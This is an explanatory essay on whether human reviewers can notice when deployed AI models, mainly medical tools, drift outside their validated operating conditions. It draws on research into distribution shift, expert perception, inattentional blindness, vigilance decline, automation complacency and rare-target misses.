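# Can human reviewers tell when a deployed AI model has left its validated operating conditions?

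## What validated operating conditions are, and what a reviewer sees when a model leaves them

Validation means testing an AI model on cases with known answers so people can decide whether to rely on it. The result is usually a number, such as the share of X-rays the model classified correctly, and it applies to the conditions of the test. A model's *operating envelope* is the inputs, users, settings and time period for which someone has tested its performance and found it acceptable. Any use outside the envelope is a *departure*, whether or not the model's outputs get worse.

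Many organisations rely on *reviewers* to notice when a model has left its validated operating conditions. A reviewer is a person who checks a deployed model's outputs and can accept, correct or report them, such as a radiologist who reads a scan with the software's finding beside it. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require such reviewers. In medicine, there is often little other monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after release for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Whether reviewers can fill that gap depends first on what signs of a departure they can see.

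### Why a test result belongs to its conditions

A model's performance figure applies to fewer settings than it seems to. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: patients differ from place to place, measurements do too, and both change over time. In one study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model tested at the specialist centres has therefore been tested on a different mix of patients from the mix at the other centres.

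One of their examples is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC on held-out images was 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, build and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model, its manufacturer and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Most of the model's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled its patients, so the model could lose that skill when a hospital replaced its scanners.

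A model's validated operating conditions also include its users, because they often produce its inputs. Among 40 clinicians who examined patients with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy was due to which clinician had asked. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model built on rough measurements can do worse at a new site that measures more carefully.

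Makers of medical software record some of a tool's validated operating conditions in its *intended use*, a short statement of what the tool is for and when to use it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists the intended uses of two models running at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts readmission and is meant for "quality benchmarking" at discharge. The other predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days and is meant for decision support when a patient arrives. Neither entry covers the record software, devices or staff habits that affect the model's inputs.

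In automated driving, the counterpart is the *operational design domain*, meaning the road types, speeds, weather and times of day in which a driving system is designed to work. A car can check many of these conditions with a map, a speedometer and a rain sensor. A doctor seeing one patient has no comparable instrument to show her whether this year's patients still resemble those in the test data.

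### How the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it now receives. Notation makes the types easier to tell apart. Here x is the input and y is the right answer. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is once the input is known. The numbers in the next three examples are invented.

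In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. With 800 younger and 200 older patients, it gets 760 + 160 = 920 of 1,000 right, or 92%. If the hospital then opens a geriatric ward and the proportions reverse, the model gets 190 + 640 = 830 right, or 83%, even though its accuracy within each age group hasn't changed. If the hospital had opened a student clinic instead, overall accuracy would have gone up.

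*Label shift* is a change in P(y), how common each answer is, while the cases with a given answer look the same as before. For example, a model might flag 90% of sick patients and clear 90% of healthy ones. If 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, it raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69% of its flags are right. If only 20 are sick, it raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 16% are right. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but most of the flags a reviewer works through in the second case are false.

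Something like this probably happened to Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the monthly median rose to 136 flagged patients per true case. Within the original group it was still 22.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a positive result on older troponin blood tests almost always meant a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive for many reasons. Suppose 100 patients a month test positive both before and after a hospital changes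 its test, but the number of them having a heart attack falls from 90 to 50. A model that answers "heart attack" for all of them goes from 90 correct answers a month to 50, even though no value in its input looks new.

The types overlap more than their definitions imply. Dolin and colleagues classify changes in prevalence as concept drift, and the label-shift example shows why. When the disease becomes rarer, a flagged patient's chance of being ill falls from 69% to 16%, so P(y | x) changes too. Real departures also tend to involve more than one type.

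### A change of record software

The MIMIC-III database holds the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, CareVue, with MetaVision. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true year of each stay, which the public version of the database hides, then trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The models predicted from the first 24 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in intensive care. The inputs were a few demographic facts and 181 laboratory results and vital signs, and the study covered 21,877 stays.

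The models received each measurement under a numerical code specific to the software. Heart rate was code 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision. After the switch, the column that had held heart rate was empty, so the data pipeline treated heart rate as missing. The same happened to other measurements across the record. The AUROC of a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The AUROC of three other kinds of model fell by between 0.13 and 0.22, and most did not recover quickly even when retrained every year on all the data so far.

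Nestor and colleagues then had experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed one column. The random forest's worst drop shrank to 0.06, which suggests that changes in how the data were recorded, rather than changes in the patients, were the main cause. A conventional test, with the years shuffled together, would have given little warning. The random forest on raw codes scored 0.82 on that test, while its true year-by-year average was 0.76.

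These models ran on archived records and no clinician worked with them, so the study does not show whether anyone would have noticed the problem. The evidence was in the database. At the bedside, the monitor displayed the patient's heart rate and the chart recorded it, so the only visible sign would have been a risk score that fitted the patient badly.

A fault of this kind is hard to tell from a real change in the world using the data alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity falls if people listen less, but also if two database tables fail to join and the software fills the gaps with zeros. One common method of estimating a model's current performance assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate of F1, a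 score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was off by 0.01 when listeners really had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given a better estimate. A reviewer who can look at the patient or call the customer has evidence that isn't in the data.

### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink before they photograph or remove it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it.

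The classifier cleared 84.1% of the 107 benign moles without ink and 45.8% with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Detection of melanomas rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one lesion. When the researchers cropped the inked photographs down to the lesion, the classifier cleared 97.2% of the benign moles, leaving three false alarms. This strongly suggests that the mole's surroundings caused the additional false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the training images contained more ink around melanomas than around benign moles, and that the classifier therefore learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Researchers are still cleaning up such images. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes outlining the ink marks by hand in a widely used 2019 collection of skin images.

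The ink that caused the problem was visible in the middle of the photograph. But ink is common in skin clinics, and a dermatologist would have no particular reason to think it affected the software. How often the problem arose would also depend on who used the tool, because dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark lesions at different rates and in different ways, as Finlayson and colleagues note.

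### What there is to notice

A reviewer might notice an *out-of-distribution input* (one unlike those the model was built and tested on), a single wrong output, or a changed error rate. To recognise an out-of-distribution input, she needs some idea of what the test data looked like. To catch a wrong output, she needs her own view of the right answer. This is hardest in a *silent failure*, where the wrong output looks as plausible as a right one and comes with no error message. To detect a changed error rate, she needs a record of past errors and enough new cases to compare with it.

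One wrong output is poor evidence that a model has left its validated operating conditions. The melanoma classifier raised false alarms on 17 of 107 benign moles under good conditions, so a dermatologist who used it would have regularly overruled it. The ink caused more mistakes of the same kind, so only a count of them would have shown the difference.

A model can also receive unusual inputs without performing worse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) followed a chest X-ray model through the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital group, using 239,235 images. Radiologists all knew that a new disease had arrived. Software that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the shift after a delay. The model had left its validated operating conditions, but its average AUROC across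 14 findings hardly changed. Such an average can hide a problem with one finding, as the study also shows.

Accuracy can even improve when the inputs shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 14 shifts on models for tabular data. The effects ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points in accuracy to a loss of 83.5, and seven of the shifts did too little damage to count as harmful. Yet 12 of 15 existing detection methods flagged the shift with the 9.4-point gain essentially every time. A shift lowers accuracy only to the extent that it moves cases into the region where the model makes mistakes, so unfamiliar inputs elsewhere do no harm. The detection methods were automatic, but a person who reports every unfamiliar input would also flag harmless shifts.

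The reverse case, in which a model gets worse on inputs that look normal, is more worrying. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predicted risk had gone from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to about 2.7 times. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline, so a surgeon would have seen familiar sorts of patients, with sicker ones correctly scored above healthier ones. No single outcome could have revealed the error, since a patient given a 7.6% risk is expected to survive. It was visible only when predictions were compared with deaths across many patients.

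This is why Dolin and colleagues want separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount. Reviewers also need to know whether they are being told that a patient is unlike those the model was tested on or that the model has been wrong more often since March, because either can be true without the other.

### From a cue to a response

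For a reviewer to detect a departure and do some good, five things have to happen:

1. The departure leaves a cue.
2. The cue reaches the reviewer.
3. The reviewer notices it.
4. The reviewer blames the model, and not her own judgement or the case in hand.
5. The reviewer acts.

Losses compound across the steps, so an organisation can have competent people at every step and still miss most departures. For example, if each of the five steps went right 80% of the time (a made-up figure), given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

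Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which presents a framework for human oversight that grew out of a research seminar. They treat monitoring as a search for cues that continues until the evidence justifies stepping in. It has three conditions, which are *availability* (the relevant information is accessible, observable and timely), *detection* (the overseer notices it) and *interpretation* (the overseer correctly judges how likely and how serious a problem it indicates). They apply the framework to four worked examples but do not measure how often each condition fails.

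A cue that reviewers cannot see needs a different remedy from one they can see but fail to detect. In the Boston records, the cue was a set of emptied columns that the doctor at the bedside could not see. Training her to be more alert would not have helped, but a notice that half the model's inputs were missing might have helped a lot. The ink was visible to anyone, so it would have been useful to know that this classifier responds to ink. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research on how people judge AI systems, similarly says that the relevance and availability of cues depend on the system, while detecting and using them depends on the person. Before an organisation retrains staff who missed a departure, it should first check that their screens showed a cue they could have detected.

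The framework treats blaming the model as part of interpretation, and this step may get the least thought. Most cues can be explained without a fault in the model. Davis and colleagues saw signs in the last year of data that fewer patients were coming back than Vanderbilt's readmission model predicted. The model could have been going out of date, or the hospital could have been improving its care. Heart surgeons whose patients survive more often than EuroSCORE predicts face the same question, and could easily credit their own skill. A junior doctor who disagrees with a risk score may instead decide that she has misread the patient.

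A reviewer who notices that a model has left its validated conditions may still be unable to act. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists. Davis and colleagues point out that licences for commercial models may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish *real-time oversight*, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from *systemic oversight*, in which someone watches many cases together and can retrain or redesign the system. A departure usually needs systemic oversight, but most reviewers work in real time, so they have to report problems to the people who can change the system. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee to receive such reports and a set process for frontline staff to send them. Without that process, a dermatologist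 could correctly overrule all 58 false alarms and spare those people a needless procedure, but the classifier would still score ink as melanoma at the next clinic that uses it.

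## How experts notice that something is wrong

Even when there is a visible sign that a model has left its validated operating conditions, a reviewer still has to notice it and connect it with the model. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing mostly in urgent or dangerous jobs, such as firefighting, nursing and operating nuclear plants. Experienced workers in these jobs tend to notice trouble because events differ from what they expected. This makes them good at spotting anomalies in work they have practised, but much less reliable outside it.

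### Recognition and broken expectations

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how fire commanders make decisions when they have very little time. They interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult fires and rescues, and identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. At fewer than 12% of these points, they found signs that the commander had compared two or more options. At over 80%, he had recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way.

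In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) calls this process the *recognition-primed decision model*. When a commander recognises a situation, four things come to mind: goals he can reasonably pursue, cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem. Then he acts and watches what happens. If events go against his expectations, he has probably misunderstood the situation, so he reassesses it.

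In one of Klein's examples, a commander found a fire climbing a laundry chute in a four-storey apartment building. He had seen no smoke from outside, so he judged that the fire had just started and expected his crews to get above it in time. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. He walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the eaves and realised that the fire had reached the top floor. He stopped trying to put it out, called a second alarm and began search and rescue.

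An expert's expectations can be quite precise. At a plastics factory, another commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A novice who didn't know to expect the color change would have noticed nothing odd.

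These accounts come from memory, and Klein accepts that the interviewees may have compared options unconsciously. The same interviews also include a case in which recognition failed. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station in midwinter, with flames over 50 feet high. The local chiefs had never met anything like it and spent two days trying to work out what to do. Klein and colleagues describe them as reduced to the level of novices. The fire was contained after seven days, largely because consultants who had dealt with fires of that size saw at once what was needed.

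The chiefs at least knew that the situation was beyond their expertise. A reviewer may get no such warning, and the surgeons who used EuroSCORE got none.

### How people explain early cues away

In 1986, the management researcher David Cowan published a theory that people detect a problem when small discrepancies add up and pass a threshold. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, compared this theory with more than 1,000 incident accounts from earlier research and eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They think it leaves out the hard part, which is recognizing that something is a discrepancy.

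In one example, an experienced nurse was walking past a newborn baby when she noticed that its colour was off and its skin was mottled. The chart showed that its temperature had dropped over four readings, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She fetched the doctor immediately. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee nurse looking after the baby had also noticed the falling temperature, but had responded by turning up the heat in the incubator.

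The trainee had an explanation for the falling temperature that suggested an obvious remedy. Klein, Pliske and colleagues call such an explanation a *frame*, and argue that a person's frame affects which facts she notices. To detect a problem, she has to start doubting the frame. They suspect that each anomaly she explains away strengthens her commitment to it. They therefore predict, but had not tested, that decisive evidence has less effect after a series of minor anomalies than it would alone. If they are right, reviewers will find it harder to catch a model that gets worse gradually than one that fails suddenly, even if both eventually produce equally strong evidence.

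Another of their cases is closer to model review, because the nurse had to doubt an instrument. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. A test strip read between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 counted as critical. The nurse didn't believe the result and repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were faulty or she had rinsed them with hot water instead of cold. Finally she asked for a laboratory test, which gave 25.

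She was explaining data away too, and would have been wrong to if the strip had been working. She was right because she knew that large babies are prone to low blood sugar, and she could prove the strip wrong because the hospital had a better test. A reviewer who distrusts a model's risk score often has no better test to check it against.

The nurse had also formed her own impression of the baby. Klein, Pliske and colleagues hypothesise that people who are given a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who have to assess it themselves. A reviewer who reads the model's output first also starts with a computer's assessment.

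### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied the errors of intuition and Gary Klein its successes, but when they compared their views, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however experienced they are.

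Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply reasonably well to people who review AI models, though the two were not writing about them. Whether a reviewer has valid cues depends on the task. A radiologist who checks a fracture finding can look at the bone in the image. The ink that misled the melanoma classifier was also a regular cue, and a dermatologist could in principle have learned that it went with false alarms. A single EuroSCORE prediction gave a reviewer no cue.

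Many model errors probably fall between these extremes, for example when a model is slightly worse on older patients. People are poor at learning such weak patterns. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to finding weak cues and applying them consistently. Organisations therefore have good reason to use a model where the cues are too weak for people, but a reviewer's sense that the model is wrong deserves the least trust in those cases.

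Poor feedback is usually the bigger problem. If a dermatologist accepts the classifier's assessment that a mole is benign, the patient goes home and nobody examines the tissue. The dermatologist will learn of a mistake only if a melanoma becomes apparent later, and the patient may be seeing a different doctor by then. She gets quick, clear answers only about the moles she removes.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein use psychologist Robin Hogarth's term *wicked environment* for settings where this happens. Hogarth's example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Reviewers can face a milder version of this problem. If a doctor treats a patient because of a high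 risk score and the patient does well, the score may have been right and the treatment effective, or the patient may never have been in danger. Even good feedback may not be enough, since physicians in one experiment received it and still did not learn.

Reviewers also cannot rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak. A reviewer who has approved a thousand outputs without a complaint may feel that she knows the model well, but if nobody checked those outputs, she has learned very little about its errors.

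### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Model review similarly draws on two kinds of knowledge. A reviewer with expertise in the subject can form her own view of the right answer and so catch a wrong output. If she also has experience of how a particular model fails, she knows when to be suspicious and what to look for. A dermatologist can be excellent at recognising melanoma without knowing that ink misleads the classifier.

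People who work with conventional instruments learn how those instruments fail. Klein, Pliske and colleagues cite research on nuclear-plant operators, who cannot judge the state of the plant from the control-room displays alone and must also know which sensors are malfunctioning and what repairs are under way. They suggest that a novice may believe everything a system reports, run into trouble and then decide never to trust it again. A skilled operator knows which conditions produce misleading readings, and why.

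Reviewers of AI models seldom get enough confirmed errors to reach that stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day for 250 days a year, 2% of them are wrong, and she eventually learns the truth about one case in ten. She sees 250 wrong outputs in the year but knows about only 25 of them, and those 25 may have several causes. An update to the model can make some of what she has learned obsolete. A departure from the validated conditions can do the same, because it may produce errors that never occurred before.

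### The gorilla in the lung scan

Experts can miss a large, visible anomaly when they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. Each radiologist viewed five scans, each containing about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five consecutive images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed 12 of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

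Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to another task. The radiologists did no worse than the 25 untrained observers who did the same task, all of whom missed the gorilla.

A gorilla in a scan has no medical meaning, so a radiologist arguably loses nothing by ignoring it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as a probable sign of skill, since experts filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison. This filtering is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to notice that a model has left its validated conditions, because details that experts ignore can still mislead the model. Skin ink, for example, is irrelevant to a dermatologist's diagnosis but misled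 the classifier.

Experts also miss unexpected things that do matter to their work. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, with 1,153 participants. The unexpected item was missed by 56% of experts and 62% of novices. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the true effect could be a clear advantage or a slight disadvantage. In the nine comparisons where the item was relevant to the experts' field, their estimated odds of noticing it were only 1.13 times as high as novices'.

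The results varied widely between tasks:

| Unexpected item | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 50 of 75 police officers (67%) | 42 of 100 police trainees (42%) |
| Oxygen supply coming loose in a video of a resuscitation | 13 of 43 advanced life-support providers (30%) | 11 of 56 people with basic or no formal training (20%) |
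| Patient's head movements and a leaking catheter in a video of surgery | 10 of 31 anaesthesiologists (32%) | 28 of 46 medical students (61%) |

Most of these studies were small. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need more than 1,000 participants to detect the average effect reliably, but the median study had 73. They suggest that expertise frees attention only when the main task has become nearly automatic. The radiologists in the gorilla study found only 55% of the lung nodules they were searching for, so the search had not become nearly automatic for them.

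Experts see more within the task they have practised. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, researchers briefly showed people a chest X-ray before an unrelated detection task. A nodule on one side of an upright X-ray drew radiologists' attention to that side, but not untrained people's. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. They also count recognising that a case fits no familiar category as a mark of real expertise.

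I take the two sets of findings to be compatible.

Radiologists are good at finding what they look for, but they don't usually look for the effect of a new scanner on a piece of software.

### Holding on to the first diagnosis

An expert who has noticed the cues may still fail to revise an assessment that no longer fits, despite having the evidence and the opportunity to do so. *Behind Human Error* (1994), a book about accidents in complex systems, calls this *fixation*. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied it in operators handling real and simulated emergencies in settings such as nuclear plants and steel mills. They describe three patterns. In "everything but that", operators jump between explanations without considering the right one. In "this and nothing else", they repeat the same action or recheck the same readings without result. In "everything is O.K.", they discount the signs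 that anything is wrong.

People who fixate have often started from a judgement that was reasonable given the evidence they had at the time. This makes the "everything is O.K." fixation a particular danger in model review, because the reviewer knows that the model passed its tests, and it may have worked well for months before conditions changed. Experience may not protect her, since Klein, Pliske and colleagues suggest that fixation may even be more common among experts, who are better at finding explanations for inconvenient data.

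People are often right to discount odd evidence, though. The melanoma classifier regularly raised false alarms even without ink, and those didn't mean it had left its validated conditions. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the cue that should have alerted someone. De Keyser and Woods describe patterns found in particular cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often fixation happens.

When people do escape from a fixation, it is usually because someone with a fresh point of view has joined them. *Behind Human Error* bases this claim on a 1987 study in which Woods and colleagues examined how operators corrected mistaken assessments. The newcomer sees the current evidence without having spent hours or months explaining away the earlier evidence.

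### Choosing reviewers

An organisation should choose reviewers for their skill at the specific task, which a job title or years of service may not reveal. Some of the signs that neonatal nurses use to detect infection are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse with 20 years on adult wards could be confidently wrong about a newborn. Experienced reviewers can also be influenced by the model. In mammography, experience reduces but does not remove *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

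Subject experts also need to work with someone who sees the model's confirmed errors across many users or sites, such as an engineer or a hospital's data specialist. That person may not be able to read a scan but would know if false alarms had doubled since the scanners changed. It would also make sense to occasionally bring in someone who has not been using the model, since adding people helps only if they know or see different things. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* notes that a team can attend to more cues than any one member and bring a wider range of expertise, but that teams also have their own ways of failing.

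Finally, reviewers need to know that they should look for departures from validated conditions. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists are trained to look for incidental findings, meaning significant findings other than the one they were asked about, and may have specific search strategies for them. A hospital that wants its radiologists to notice when a new scanner causes the software to make errors should tell them that the scanner has changed and which errors to look for.

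## Why people who watch reliable systems miss their failures

A radiologist who knows which errors a new scanner causes may still read hundreds of correct AI outputs before one of those errors appears. The radiologist may then miss it, because people lose attention during long watches, monitor a machine less closely once its behaviour seems stable, and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists first showed these effects with clocks, gauges and simple search tasks, and researchers have since found related lapses in doctors who receive advice from AI.

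### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published experiments in which people watched a clock hand that normally moved one step at a time. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* reports that the hand jumped two steps about 12 times per half-hour, and the person watching had to press a button each time. Sessions usually lasted two hours.

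Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on this research from the US National Research Council. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

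Psychologists still disagree about what changes when a reviewer's catch rate falls. Many use signal detection theory, which separates two influences on that rate. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones, and the *criterion* (c) is how much evidence they need before flagging a case. For example, a reviewer might flag 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of sound ones at the start of a shift, but 50% and 2% at the end. Her d′ is about 2 both times, so she tells the cases apart as well as before, but her c has risen from 0 to about 1, which means she has become more reluctant to flag them.

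In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream for a while. During these lapses they flag nothing, correctly or incorrectly, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

The decline is real but may be a small part of the problem for AI review. Someone watching a clock has nothing to do between signals, whereas a reviewer usually has to respond to every output. The decline levels off within about 35 minutes and a break can reverse it, so it could explain why a reviewer misses an error late in a session, but not why she fails for weeks to notice that a model has left its validated operating conditions.

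### Automation with a steady record

*Complacency* is the usual name for monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for it with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. The gauges went wrong 16 times every ten minutes. The software caught either 14 of these faults (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and the participant had to catch the rest. The software's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for another.

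The group with changing reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. When the software stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

Participants whose software always missed seven of every 16 faults monitored it as poorly as those whose software always missed two, so high reliability did not cause the poor monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people form a view of a machine early and that repetition strengthens it. If so, a reviewer could become complacent about a mediocre model, as long as its errors came at a steady rate.

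The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers two experiments with 40 participants. The difference between constant and changing reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, the difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently. Complacency in these experiments depended on having other work to do at the same time, as most reviewers do. Experts become complacent too, and practice alone does not prevent it, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of later studies.

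### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the *prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that it is hard to get rid of.

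People seem to miss rare failures mainly because they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so the true average may be lower.

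Feedback made the shift larger. When people learn after each image whether they were right, most of the feedback confirms that they were right to report nothing, which teaches them how rare targets are. Reviewers need feedback to learn how a model fails, but frequent confirmation that the model was right may make them less willing to flag an error. Airports partly address this problem by inserting images of fake threats among those of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often.

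*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for why people miss rare targets. The researchers had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether the person's mind had wandered. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. On searches that contained a T, people's minds wandered more in the 10% group. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, rarity itself explained little of the difference in misses between the groups, though the researchers still think it has some direct effect.

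Both explanations may be right. Participants in the mind-wandering experiment received no feedback, and the shift in criterion tends to be smaller without feedback. A reviewer who rarely hears whether she was right may therefore be more likely to let her mind wander than to become too strict about what counts as a failure. If so, breaks and varied work would help more than reminders that errors have serious consequences.

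Some misses are easier to prevent. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare and often press the wrong key out of habit. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An undo button is easy to add, but it can only help a reviewer who has already noticed the error.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer might catch a model's usual errors but miss a new kind that appears after a change of scanner.

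### The first failure

Reviewers may miss the first failure after a long reliable period because they have had no recent reason to check the model closely, they expect errors to be rare, and they may not know what the failure would look like.

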